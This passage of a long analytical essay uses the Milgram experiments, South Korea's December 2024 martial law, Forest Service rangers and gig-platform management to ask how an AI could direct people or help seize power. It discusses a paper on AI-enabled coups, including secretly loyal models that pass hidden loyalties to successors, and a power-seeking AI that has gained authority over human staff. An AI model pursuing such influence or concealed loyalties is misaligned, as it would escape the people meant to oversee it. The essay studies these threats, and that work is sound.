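Some of Milgram's procedures were looser than his published accounts suggest. Haslam and colleagues point out that, in recordings, the experimenter often went beyond his four scripted prompts to keep participants going. Many participants also appear to have doubted that the shocks were real, and pressing the last switch showed little obedience if they suspected the shocks were fake. Milgram's 1974 book also left out the awkward result of a version in which the learner was a friend or relative of the participant. Only 15% went to the end in that version, which *Stanley Milgram's Obedience to Authority "Relationship" Condition* examines.

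Ethical rules now prevent researchers from repeating the full experiment. Grzyb and Dolinski ran a shortened version in Poland that stopped at the tenth switch, 150 volts, and 36 of 40 people in the usual role reached it. Among participants who had first taught the learner the material, 31 of 40 did, but the difference could be due to chance. Some people are evidently still as willing to continue under mild pressure as some were in 1962, though nobody knows how many of these participants would have continued to 450 volts.

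Milgram's explanation was that people under an authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and stop feeling responsible for the result. *Working Toward the Experimenter* (Reicher, Haslam and Smith, 2012), whose title deliberately echoes Kershaw's, argues instead that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and wanted to help him make a worthwhile contribution to science. (This is Alexander Haslam, not the Nick Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*.)

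The experimenter's prompts are their best evidence. The first three were requests or appeals to the needs of the experiment, and they generally worked. The fourth, the only clear order, told participants that they had no other choice, and people who heard it refused. That is hard to explain if participants were simply obeying orders. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that the fourth prompt also broke a promise, since participants had heard at the start that they could leave whenever they liked. They mention that people obeyed just as much in an experiment presented as a commercial marketing test as when they thought they were serving science. They also stress how distressed many participants were, which does not suggest enthusiasm.

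The idea of committed followers describes Greiser much better than it describes a participant who begged the experimenter to check on the learner. But it explains why a principal gains so much when people accept its purpose. A participant who believed in the experiment had a reason to overcome his distress, and the experimenter did not need to threaten him.

### Why an AI would need people to grant it authority

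Greiser could say he had spoken to Hitler, and Trapp told his men that the order came from the highest quarter. The note on Hitler's private paper was enough because its readers knew whose paper it was. An AI system has no such authority unless people give it some. By default, it is like the experimenter in Milgram's study who left the room and gave instructions by telephone. The results of that experiment suggest that if the system's intermediaries disliked the task, many would quietly do less and report that all was well.

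People can give an AI that standing, however. In one of Milgram's versions, the experimenter left an apparent fellow participant in charge of choosing the shocks, and 11 of 20 people gave the maximum shock. In another, the fellow participant only suggested raising the shocks, and 4 of 20 did so. The groups were small, and Haslam and colleagues think the difference came from how firm the instructions were. The first result is still a warning that an ordinary person with no expertise and only borrowed authority could get people to obey about as often as a scientist could. An AI that a company had put in charge might also benefit from borrowed authority. Other experiments have directly tested whether people obey a machine as readily as a person.

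Expertise could replace some of this authority. Blass (1999), in *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years*, showed students part of Milgram's film and asked why the man in it kept giving shocks. They ranked the experimenter's scientific expertise and his right to give orders almost equally high. The students were guessing at the man's motives, but their answer is plausible. An AI system could gain a reputation for expertise by being right about other things, without anyone deciding to put it in charge.

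Shared purpose might be harder for an AI to obtain. Hitler could leave much unsaid because a large movement already wanted what he wanted, or expected to profit from it. An AI whose aims were strange to people would have to spell out each instruction, and each would give someone a chance to object, as South Korean soldiers in effect did when they held back during the martial law of December 2024. An AI that controlled promotions and budgets would face less of this problem. Its managers would study what it rewarded and compete to supply more of it, including measures it had never asked for and might not have wanted. To prevent that, it would have to reject such measures openly when they reached it, whereas Hitler usually approved them.

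## South Korea's martial law of December 2024: soldiers who held back

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, announced martial law on television and sent soldiers and police to parliament. The constitution obliges a president to lift martial law when a majority of all lawmakers demands it, so to keep it in force Yoon had to stop at least 150 of the 300 members from voting. At 01:02 the 190 who had got in voted unanimously to end it, and martial law was over about six hours after it began. Soldiers who stalled for an hour or two helped to defeat the order, unlike the policemen at Józefów, whose refusal saved nobody.

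### What Yoon ordered

Yoon was commander-in-chief, and the constitution let him declare martial law in a war or a similar emergency. South Korea was not at war, but the opposition controlled parliament and had been impeaching officials and cutting the budget. A criminal court found in February 2026 that Yoon had decided on 1 December to take control of parliament, by force if necessary, and had left the detailed planning to his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun. The Asia Business Daily's *Seizing Parliament Is Equivalent to Treason* translates the court's summary of its judgment.

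The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. Its verdict, which appears in English as The Korea Herald's *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, describes the orders. Soldiers flew to parliament by helicopter, and some broke windows to get in. Yoon told the special forces commander to break down the doors and drag out everyone inside. He phoned the national police chief six times, and the police sealed the grounds. Some lawmakers climbed over the wall, and others never got in. Troops also entered the National Election Commission, where they filmed the computer systems and took the phones of staff on duty. The defence minister told the military's counterintelligence command to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the speaker of parliament and the party leaders.

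It is undisputed that the troops went in and that parliament voted, but witnesses disagree about what Yoon said. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon told him over a secure phone to "drag out the people inside", as The Korea Times (2025) reported. The defence minister replied that he had told commanders to bring out *yowon* (personnel), which sounds like *uiwon* (lawmakers). Yoon denied giving the order when a judge asked him, according to JURIST's *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers* (2025). The Constitutional Court found that he had given it. It also rejected his claim that he had declared martial law only as a warning, since he had used troops to obstruct parliament.

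According to the February court, some of the testimony conflicted because the defence minister had described the commanders' missions in hints. He had not told them the whole plan, partly for secrecy and partly because they might resist. The commanders guessed roughly what he meant but thought it might never happen. Hitler's officials had turned his hints into measures of their own because they shared his aims or wanted his favour, but most Korean officers had no such reason to act on what the minister left unsaid.

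### Who held back

The law professor Yoomin Won lists several people who resisted in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025).

| Who | Order or request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who approved flights over Seoul | Let the special forces' helicopters through | Refused three times because nobody would clearly state their purpose |
| Colonel Yoon Bi-na and six other lawyers at the counterintelligence command | Seize the election commission's servers | Objected that this would be unconstitutional |
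| Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, legal director of the army's 1st Corps | Help set up a joint situation room with the police | Reported that the order was illegal, and the corps sent no troops |
| Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service | Help to arrest politicians | Did not do it |
| Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command | Bring lawmakers out of parliament | Told troops not to cross the Seogang Bridge, on the way to parliament |
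| Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki, at parliament | Drag out lawmakers and disperse the crowd | Responded passively |

Won estimates that the refusals over airspace delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes. They landed at 23:40, 82 minutes before the vote. If they had landed at 23:00, the soldiers would have had about two hours, and fewer lawmakers would have been inside when they arrived. Colonel Kim withheld his approval because the request was incomplete, and did not have to decide whether martial law was legal. His approval was a routine step, like the ones that held up the Oakland programme.

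Won also counts the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, as an objector because he did not cooperate with the order to arrest lawmakers, although his officers had sealed parliament. The Constitutional Court removed him from office for carrying out orders he clearly knew were unlawful, according to Star Tribune's *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement*. Mok Hyun-tae, who ran parliament's security guard, kept restricting access even after staff protested, but quietly let some lawmakers in.

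Prosecutors have disagreed about Colonel Cho's conduct at the bridge. One special prosecutor did not charge him, having decided that he had been passive or had in effect refused. The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports that a second team indicted him on 19 August 2026. It says that he sent units towards parliament with batons and did not immediately withdraw them after his superior told him to remove lawmakers. Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* mentions evidence that he told units waiting at the bridge to leave their firearms in the vehicles and take their batons. His lawyers say that he thought the deployment was an unannounced counter-terrorism drill, and that he kept the men at the bridge to avoid a confrontation. An officer who tells armed men to wait may be refusing an order, preparing to carry it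 out with less force, or still undecided.

The Constitutional Court said parliament could vote quickly thanks to citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. But some of the restraint came from Yoon himself, who had ordered the troops not to carry live ammunition, according to the February court. That court also described the operation as crude and poorly prepared, so a better plan might have succeeded even with the same reluctant soldiers.

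### What the courts have decided

In February, the court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. It gave the defence minister 30 years, the police chief 12 and Mok three, and acquitted two of the eight defendants. Yoon has appealed, and prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty. The Seoul High Court is due to rule on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

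In September another court sentenced five senior commanders to between nine and 18 years, as The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reported. A Korean article, *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형* ("Martial law commanders all get prison terms"; 최, 2026), reports the court's reasoning. Yoon had told Lee Jin-woo, head of the Capital Defense Command, to have lawmakers carried out one by one, and Lee had passed the order down. The court counted it in Lee's favour that he had told his men to go unarmed and that they used no direct force. But it attributed the lack of force to the passivity of field commanders and soldiers and to the citizens' resistance, and it did not clear him of taking part in the insurrection. Kwak received the shortest sentence, partly because he had told investigators what happened.

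The Supreme Court has so far concluded only one of Yoon's cases. In July it upheld his seven-year sentence for bypassing his cabinet, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using his security forces to resist arrest, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). In November a court acquitted Choo Kyung-ho, the ruling party's former floor leader, of obstructing the vote, as The Korea Times reported in *Daegu mayor acquitted of obstructing martial law vote* (2026).

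In the latest ruling, on 4 December 2026, an appeals court cut Yoon's sentence for sending drones into North Korea from 30 years to 23 (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026). He had hoped the drones would provoke an attack and give him a pretext for martial law. The judgment is hard to reconcile with that of the February court, which found too little evidence that Yoon had been preparing martial law for about a year. In this case the military did fly the drones, which would have looked much more like ordinary military work than dragging lawmakers out of parliament.

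### Why each officer watches the others

The political scientist Naunihal Singh offers a way to understand such nights in *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws on interviews about coup attempts in Ghana. He argues that a coup is mainly a coordination problem, though people often imagine it as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election, which the more popular side wins. Most officers want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so each acts on what he expects the others to do. Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable, for example by taking over the national broadcaster.

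A small invented example shows how this works. The numbers are an officer's gains and losses, with −10 standing for a long prison sentence.

| The officer's choice | If martial law holds | If it collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the order fully | +1 | −10 |
| Obey slowly | −1 | −2 |
| Refuse openly | −5 | 0 |

If an officer thinks martial law has a chance *q* of holding, full obedience is worth 11*q* − 10 to him on average, slow obedience *q* − 2, and refusal −5*q*. His best choice is to obey fully if *q* is above 4/5, refuse if it is below 1/3, and obey slowly in between. Because that middle range is wide, an officer who is unsure will tend to obey slowly. When others notice, they lower their own estimates of *q*, and some who would have obeyed fully slow down too.

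Everyone in Seoul could watch events on television, so with the vote at 01:02 all the officers learned at the same time that martial law had probably failed, and each knew that the others had learned it too.

The theory fits the later hesitation better than the early refusals. The first helicopter request came at 22:46, 19 minutes after the announcement, when Colonel Kim could have had little idea what other officers would do. The lawyers objected on legal grounds. Kim Hyung-ki later testified that a soldier's duty to obey applies only to missions that defend the country and its people. Won attributes such conduct to professional conscience, which does not depend on predicting who will win. There is also little direct evidence that one unit slowed down because it had heard about another. A few people may have acted on principle and made it safer for others to wait.

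Most of Singh's cases are also attempts to overthrow a government. Yoon was already president, so his officers had more reason than officers in those cases to expect one another to obey.

The trials may change what officers do next time. Suppose the penalty for slowly obeying a failed order rises from 2 to 6, because courts imprison people like Mok. Slow obedience is then the best choice only when *q* is between 60% and about 67%. An officer who thinks martial law has a 50% chance of succeeding would now refuse openly, while one who thinks the chance is 75% would obey fully, because slow obedience would no longer protect him enough.

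### The general who refused in Beijing

In May 1989, when protesters filled Tiananmen Square, Major General Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, one of China's best units. He refused an oral order to lead his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law. A military court later sent him to prison for five years, and other officers took over his army. Crowds blocked the first troops to enter the city, so the leadership waited two weeks, gathered units from across the country and sent them in with live ammunition on the night of 3 June. Soldiers from Xu's army were among those who fired on civilians. The troops killed hundreds of people, and possibly thousands.

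Xu was more senior than anyone in the table of Korean objectors and refused more clearly than most of them, yet he did not stop the operation, because China's leaders had time to replace him. If half of all commanders would refuse, and each decides independently, a ruler who can ask ten in turn will fail to find a willing one only about once in 1,000 attempts. Yoon had two and a half hours before parliament voted, which left little time to replace a colonel waiting at a bridge. No Chinese legislature was in a position to end martial law with a vote, so a delay did much less damage to the plan.

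Yoon's side may have tried to choose willing commanders in advance. Financial News (2026) reports that a special prosecutor has accused Yeo In-hyung, the head of counterintelligence, of blocking the promotion of generals who opposed martial law. Most of the senior commanders did send their troops, but the plan also needed colonels, lawyers and ordinary soldiers, and nobody seems to have screened them.

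### A ruler who needs fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove this check. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and enough of them can stop him by refusing. If AI systems can do their jobs, he no longer needs their cooperation.

Their argument rests on three dangers. A head of state or company could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only that person. Someone could secretly train a system to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone. If such systems helped build their successors, they could pass on the hidden loyalty. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, hack or design weapons far better than its opponents.

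Replacing every soldier would require machines that can seize a building and carry people out of it, but much of the check on a ruler could disappear before then. Of the 12 people in the table of Korean objectors, ten did staff work. They approved flights, gave legal advice or helped to run an intelligence service, and software could take over this work well before it could replace troops. Won's list favours officers with names and titles over soldiers who moved slowly, so the true share of objectors who did staff work is probably lower. Even so, an automated system that approved any flight with the right access code would have let the helicopters through 40 minutes earlier.

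AI staff would also change Singh's coordination problem. Seven military lawyers can reach different opinions, and each may wait to hear what the others think, whereas seven copies of one model would probably give the same answer. A ruler whose systems always obeyed would not have to worry about hesitation spreading among them. But if the systems had all learned to refuse, the ruler might not find another one that would carry out the order.

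### Building the refusal in

Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers and governments to agree on rules that stop AI systems from helping with a coup, even when the head of the company or the state asks. Systems in government and the military should follow the law instead of one person's wishes. Independent auditors would check systems for hidden loyalties, and strong security would keep insiders from tampering with training. Several bodies should also have access to the most capable systems, so that no small group has them to itself.

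It is hard to decide what is unlawful while events are still unfolding. Yoon had the power to declare martial law, and the February court held that a declaration is not normally insurrection. His became a crime because he intended to paralyse parliament. The same court accepted that Mok, under pressure of time, would have found it hard to judge whether his orders were legal. An AI system might do no better, but it could refuse in a few clear cases, such as when asked to help keep lawmakers from voting, without settling every constitutional question.

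Even a narrow rule is easy to evade if each system sees only a small part of the plan. A request for a flight path, for example, need not mention parliament. Colonel Kim's practice of withholding approval until somebody explains the purpose would help and requires no legal judgement. It fails if the explanation is a convincing lie, as the claim of a counter-terrorism drill might have been. A system that could see related orders in other units would be more likely to detect the plan, but it would also give whoever controlled it a detailed view of the whole army.

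Commanders have reason to dislike the idea too, because in a real war an AI that mistakenly refuses could get people killed, and an enemy might try to trick it into refusing. A leader planning a coup could also retrain the systems first, so the remedy depends heavily on security and on outsiders who can inspect the training. Sharing access with more bodies makes a monopoly less likely but gives more people the chance to misuse the technology.

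These remedies mostly assume that a human is giving the orders. An AI system seeking power for itself would be in a weaker position than Yoon as long as it needed soldiers, since he had the formal authority to command them and still failed. But if the system already did the army's staff work, a rule telling it to refuse unlawful orders would be of little use, because it would be giving them. Someone outside the system would have to notice and refuse, which would only work if the plan needed that person's cooperation.

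## Forest rangers and ride-hailing drivers: directing workers out of sight

The commanders who sent troops towards South Korea's parliament could telephone their colonels but could not see what each was doing, which made it easier for some to stall. Employers of scattered workers have the same difficulty even when nobody objects to the work. In the 1950s the US Forest Service depended on rangers who worked far from their superiors and from one another, and it tried to find and train people who would share its goals. Ride-hailing and delivery companies such as Uber and Deliveroo also direct people they never see, but they use software to measure each job and rely much less on what the workers believe.

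### Five rangers and a manual

For *The Forest Ranger* (1960), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman studied five rangers in different parts of the country who fought fires, oversaw logging, looked after visitors and protected the land. Talking About Organizations' *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector*, a guide to the book, explains that the agency might easily have lost control of them because they dealt constantly with local people, including companies that wanted timber, and could come to care more about their neighbours' wishes than the agency's.

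The agency's first precaution was to make many decisions before a ranger faced them. Its manual described the situations he was likely to meet and the steps to follow in each. Kaufman called these decisions "preformed". If a rancher asked to graze cattle in the forest, for example, the ranger decided which category the request belonged to and followed the steps for it. He still had some discretion, because he chose the category.

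Headquarters also needed to know whether rangers followed the manual, so it required them to keep daily diaries of their work. One officer's entries, in the US Forest Service's *Standing Diaries*, run from 1926 to 1962 and fill most of a 383-page volume. A diary is easy to falsify on its own, but rangers also filed reports, other offices handled some of their paperwork, and inspectors visited, as they did at the Hudson's Bay Company. A ranger who invented a day's work had to make it match the reports, the paperwork and what inspectors saw. A ranger working alone also had fewer people to back up a false report than Soviet managers, who got customers and party officials to support theirs.

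Members of the public could appeal against a ranger's decision, which brought it to his superiors' attention. The agency also moved rangers regularly, before their local ties became too strong. Kaufman lists these transfers as a way to detect disobedience as well as discourage it, presumably because the next ranger would find out what the last one had been doing.

None of this would have helped much if the rangers had been incompetent or had hated the policy, so the agency looked for people who were able and willing to carry it out. It recruited mainly from one profession, forestry, trained its recruits further and promoted from within. Rangers mostly did what headquarters wanted because they had come to want it too, which Kaufman called "voluntary conformity".

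Kaufman studied only five of several hundred rangers, and the agency used all of these methods at once. His evidence that headquarters kept control is therefore stronger than his evidence about which method was responsible. Rangers who agreed with the manual might have followed it without keeping diaries, or years of diaries and inspections might have led them to agree with it.

### What became of the uniform workforce

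Kaufman saw a danger in this success, because people who agreed so thoroughly might adapt badly when the world around them changed. In 2017 he wrote in *Let's Look Again* that this worry had proved justified.

A 1981 national survey of the agency's staff may help explain what went wrong. Ben Twight and his colleagues concluded from it that rangers' values were close to those of the people who used the forests' resources and strongly at odds with those of environmentalists. They suspected that the hiring and promotion practices Kaufman had described were the cause. Frequent transfers could stop a ranger from becoming too friendly with one logging company, but they did not change an outlook that the whole profession shared with the industry.

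Outsiders eventually forced the agency to change. New environmental laws required it to add scientists who were not foresters to its planning teams, according to a history chapter by the Forest History Society (2018), and women fought for and won the right to work in the field. *Women Forest Rangers* (Carroll, Freemuth and Alm, 1996) dates the first two women rangers to 1979, when they joined a group of more than 620. By 2004, women made up 35% of the line officers (rangers and the managers above them) who answered an agency survey. The agency also phased out the diary.

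Tipple and Wellman (1991), who studied the forest ranger thirty years later, describe the change as a closed system opening up. In the 1950s the agency valued efficiency and economy. Later it also had to represent the public and respond to it, so rangers had to satisfy people who disagreed with headquarters and with one another.

In *Questioning Kaufman*, Fleischman (2017) doubts that the methods were ever enough by themselves. He examined today's Forest Service and India's forest departments, which have structures similar to the agency Kaufman studied, and found poorer results in both. He attributes this to politics, because groups with an interest in an agency's work can influence how it carries out a policy and get results they could not get just by changing the law. He says Kaufman ignored this. Kaufman replied that the first part of his book was about the forces headquarters had to overcome,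 including political ones. In *Kaufman's Paradox*, Iverson (2017), who had been a Forest Service economist for 29 years, sided with Fleischman and called the agency's behaviour isolationist.

Kaufman and Fleischman disagree less than they seem to. Kaufman treated local interests mainly as a pressure to resist, while Fleischman thinks an agency also needs the support of local groups. Agencies decades and continents apart differ in many ways besides politics, so Fleischman's comparison cannot prove that politics was the cause. But it does make it unlikely that an employer could produce the same unity everywhere by copying the manual, the diaries and the transfers.

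### Officials who make policy case by case

Kaufman's rangers had a manual that anticipated many of their cases, but teachers, police officers and welfare workers often have much less guidance. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that such front-line officials effectively make public policy. They have wide discretion, vague or conflicting goals, and more clients than they can serve properly, so they invent shortcuts, which become the policy that the public receives.

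Suppose a law requires a welfare office to help each family according to its need. A caseworker has 120 families and 30 hours a week for them, or 15 minutes each. That isn't enough time to assess anyone's needs, so she gives an hour to families with small children and sends most of the others a form. Nobody above her chose that rule, and she may agree entirely with the law, but a childless couple who need help will still get a form. If her colleagues are under the same pressure and adopt the same rule, it becomes the policy of the whole city.

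A longer manual would not give her more time, so she would have to choose which of its rules to follow, as Spanish officials in America did when the Council's orders conflicted. Counting her work can also backfire, because people tend to concentrate on whatever their employer measures. If the office counts closed cases, she has a reason to take the easy ones first.

### Why people work when nobody is watching

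An employer who cannot write a rule for every case might try closer supervision instead. In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), the political scientists John Brehm and Scott Gates examined how much that achieves. They distinguished between workers who slack off because they would rather be doing something else, workers who hold back because they dislike the policy, and saboteurs, who work against it. Their data included surveys of US federal employees, a survey of social workers in North Carolina, and notes on what police officers did, taken by observers who rode with their patrols.

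The employees' own preferences explained their effort best. Most worked because they thought the job was worth doing, and their colleagues' attitudes and behaviour also mattered a good deal. Supervisors had much less influence. Brehm and Gates also ran computer simulations in which employees copied one another when they were unsure how to respond to a policy. Such copying helps explain why a supervisor may struggle to change an established habit, since each employee sees far more of their colleagues than of their supervisor.

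However, supervisors do not choose whom to watch at random. If they spend more time with their weakest staff, supervision will look less useful than it is. Management may also deserve some credit for the employees' preferences, because it chose whom to hire. Police officers in patrol cars spend most of a shift alone or with a partner, so these data cannot show what constant monitoring would do.

Other surveys support this. In Minkler (2002), *Shirking and Motivations in Firms*, 82.7% of respondents to a national survey said they would very likely keep an agreement to work hard even if their employer could hardly monitor them. They ranked moral reasons first, then enjoyment of the work, pressure from colleagues and rewards. People like to think well of themselves, so the true share is probably lower. *Worker Responses to Shirking under Shared Capitalism* reports what workers said about other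 people's conduct, which is less embarrassing to discuss. Most thought they could easily tell when a colleague was slacking. Workers were most likely to act if they had a share in the company's profits or stock and either worked in teams or had a say in decisions. The effect was largest where they trusted management and had little supervision.

A ride-hailing driver usually has no team and no share in the profits, and seldom sees another driver at work. The companies monitor drivers through a phone instead of relying on colleagues to watch them.

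### How an app directs a driver

When a passenger requests a ride, the software picks a driver, usually one nearby, and sends an offer to the driver's phone. The driver has a few seconds to accept it. On delivery apps that divide the day into shifts, the software may also decide who gets to choose shifts first.

The software also sets the pay. In older systems, drivers earned a known rate for each mile and minute, and the software raised fares in areas where passengers outnumbered free drivers ("surge pricing"). Newer systems calculate a price for each trip ("dynamic pricing"), which the driver cannot check against a fixed rate. Reuben Binns and colleagues analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025). After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, drivers' pay fell and became harder to predict, the company's share rose, and drivers spent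 more time waiting for jobs. The drivers had chosen to share their data and may not be typical, and other things in the market could have changed at the same time. However, few outsiders have had such detailed records.

The phone records the trip's route and duration, and the passenger can rate the driver afterwards. Software can combine these ratings with the driver's record of accepting and cancelling jobs to decide which jobs to offer the driver next.

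It can also remove the driver. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's system automatically suspended accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation. The Dutch regulator handled the case because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the €825 million fine, which Gore-Langton's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) describes as the second-largest so far under EU privacy law.

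| | Forest ranger in the 1950s | Ride-hailing driver |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A manual that covers kinds of cases | One job at a time |
| Record of the work | A diary the ranger writes | Data the phone collects |
| Complaints from the public | An appeal that a superior hears | A rating that can affect the account directly |
| Main reasons to do it well | Professional pride and promotion | Pay and fear of losing the account |

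A ride-hailing company learns far more from a driver's phone than the Forest Service learned from a ranger's diary, but its software can still misinterpret the data. A long detour might mean fraud or a closed road. The warehouse calculation in the introduction assumed that an honest worker never fails a check. If the employer instead wrongly penalises a share *f* of honest workers, honest work earns (1 − *f*)*w* − *e*, while cheating still earns (1 − *p*)*w*. Honest work therefore earns at least as much as cheating only when (*p* − *f*) × *w* ≥ *e*. With a wage of $100 and effort that costs $30, a 30% chance of detection was just enough. If the employer also penalises 10% of honest workers, it has to catch 40% of the cheats. Making the software stricter doesn't help if *f* rises as fast as *p*.

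Wrongful penalties seem to be common. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had cut off their account at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. That is about one in seven respondents, although workers with a grievance may have been more willing to take part.

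### Declining jobs and logging off together

Drivers who cannot contest the software's decisions can still refuse the jobs it offers. In 2021 some American couriers for the delivery company DoorDash ran a campaign called #DeclineNow, urging others to turn down any order that paid less than $7. They reasoned that if everyone refused a low-paying order, the software would have to raise the pay.

The odds favour the company because a delivery app needs only one courier to accept an order, whereas the Oakland programme needed everyone's consent and one refusal could stop it. The courier who accepts may have rent due that week. If ten couriers are close enough to take an order and each has an 80% chance of declining it, the chance that all ten decline is only about 11%. For that chance to exceed 80%, each courier must be about 98% likely to decline.

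Some Uber drivers have organised mass log-offs so that the software would detect a shortage of drivers and raise fares. Mareike Möhlmann and Lior Zalmanson described this tactic in *Hands on the Wheel* (2017), drawing on interviews with drivers in London and New York and drivers' posts in an online forum. This evidence shows that drivers tried the tactic, but not how often it worked.

Drivers also share workarounds. Bloomberg reported in 2020 that people delivering for Amazon near Chicago had hung phones in trees close to where orders originated. The software apparently offered urgent jobs to the nearest phone, so a phone in a tree could give a driver a few seconds' advantage. This hurt other drivers more than it hurt Amazon, which still got its parcels delivered.

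These examples are several years old, and companies have changed their software since, so the same tricks may no longer work. More recent evidence is mostly about workers who were afraid to refuse. Simet and Bacciarelli report that, in Human Rights Watch research across a dozen countries, drivers said they had accepted rides they considered unsafe because turning them down could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. The software had no record of the danger, which a sensible dispatcher would have wanted to know about.

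Software can also penalise workers for resisting even when nobody has instructed it to. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced access to shifts for couriers who missed work. The system treated couriers who were ill or on strike the same as those who simply had not turned up.

### What the EU allows software to decide

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, limits how companies may manage people in this way. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps.

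Its best-known rule concerns employment status. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law must presume that the worker is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Its rules on software go further and cover the self-employed too:

- Only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account.
- A worker who loses an account must get written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must answer within two weeks.
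- Platforms must tell workers what their systems monitor, which factors affect decisions and how much weight the main ones carry.
- The systems may not process data about workers' emotions or private conversations, collect data while they are off work, or try to predict whether they will join a union or strike.
- Platforms must give workers a way to talk to one another privately, and must not monitor it.

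In the earlier formula, human review should reduce *f*, the share of honest workers who are penalised, but only if the reviewer has time to examine each case. Somebody who has to clear 240 suspensions in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, and will probably approve most of them, as the Ming emperors approved their secretaries' drafts. The directive addresses part of this problem by requiring platforms to employ enough people to oversee the software, to give them the authority to overrule it, and not to punish them for doing so.

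The private channel may matter more to workers who want to resist. Couriers who want to refuse low-paying orders together need to know that the others will refuse too, and they can hardly arrange that on a channel the company reads.

Most governments missed the deadline. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three countries that had adopted the required laws: Estonia, Italy and Slovakia. After the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported four in the EUobserver article *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Haász (2026) identifies the fourth as Lithuania in a Hungarian summary, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* ("Only four countries met the deadline"). Haász adds that Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had applied parts of the directive, that Cyprus and Malta already had laws on platform workers'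 employment status, and that about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans.

Germany and Denmark were among eight countries that had not published a draft. Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, had pressed the government for one and suggested requiring food-delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports that idea because German platforms often use subcontractors. The directive requires countries to give a subcontractor's couriers the same protection, but a courier who gets instructions from one company's app and wages from another company may have trouble working out whom to complain to.

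Governments that are late risk fines. In 2025 the EU's top court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a different directive, on whistle-blowers. Until national laws are in place, many workers will have to rely on older rules, such as the EU's general data protection law, which already restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people. Uber was fined under that law, but more than three years after the last of the suspensions in question, too late to help a driver who needs the account back within days.

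### What an AI manager could count

An AI principal could run a delivery business much as these companies do. It is easy to record whether, where and when a meal arrived, and if one courier declines, another will probably accept. The courier need not share or even know the AI's purpose. Under the directive, the person or company providing the service would bear the legal duties and would have to let a human decide whether to close a courier's account. The directive covers only work that people get through platforms, so an AI that supervises staff in an ordinary shop might fall outside it.

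The same approach would work badly in a forest. Suppose an AI pays a crew $40 for each acre cleared of undergrowth to reduce fire risk. Doing this properly takes an hour an acre, but a crew that skips the steep ground and leaves cut branches behind can finish in half an hour and earn $80 an hour instead of $40. Photographs might expose some of this, and the AI could add a rule about branches. The crew would then have a reason to cut corners elsewhere, perhaps by dragging the branches into a stream. Nobody will know how well the work was done until there is a fire. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in a 1991 paper on jobs with several tasks that strong rewards for the part an employer can measure draw effort away from the rest, so a fixed wage can be the better choice.

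A fixed wage works only if the crew cares about the forest, which is why the Forest Service put so much effort into recruitment and training. An AI could read every application and teach thousands of recruits at once. It would have more trouble supplying colleagues, who were an important influence in Brehm and Gates's study. It could put recruits with experienced workers, but the recruits would learn what those workers actually did, including their shortcuts. It would also have to reveal its aims in order to recruit people who share them.

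If it succeeded, it might repeat the Forest Service's mistake on a larger scale. An AI that chose every recruit by the same standard could end up with a workforce that always agreed with it, even when it was wrong. The Forest Service changed after Congress passed new laws and people it had kept out of field jobs demanded those jobs. An AI manager would also need someone outside its workforce with the power to make it change.

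## Price-fixers and militant groups: how secret organisations are exposed

The Forest Service could read its rangers' diaries, and Uber can store the details of every trip, because neither had to hide the work. Militant groups and companies that secretly fix prices also depend on people they cannot watch, but investigators may find any records they keep to check on one another and use them as evidence. If they keep no records, their own members can cheat them more easily.

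### Identical bids for the Tennessee Valley Authority

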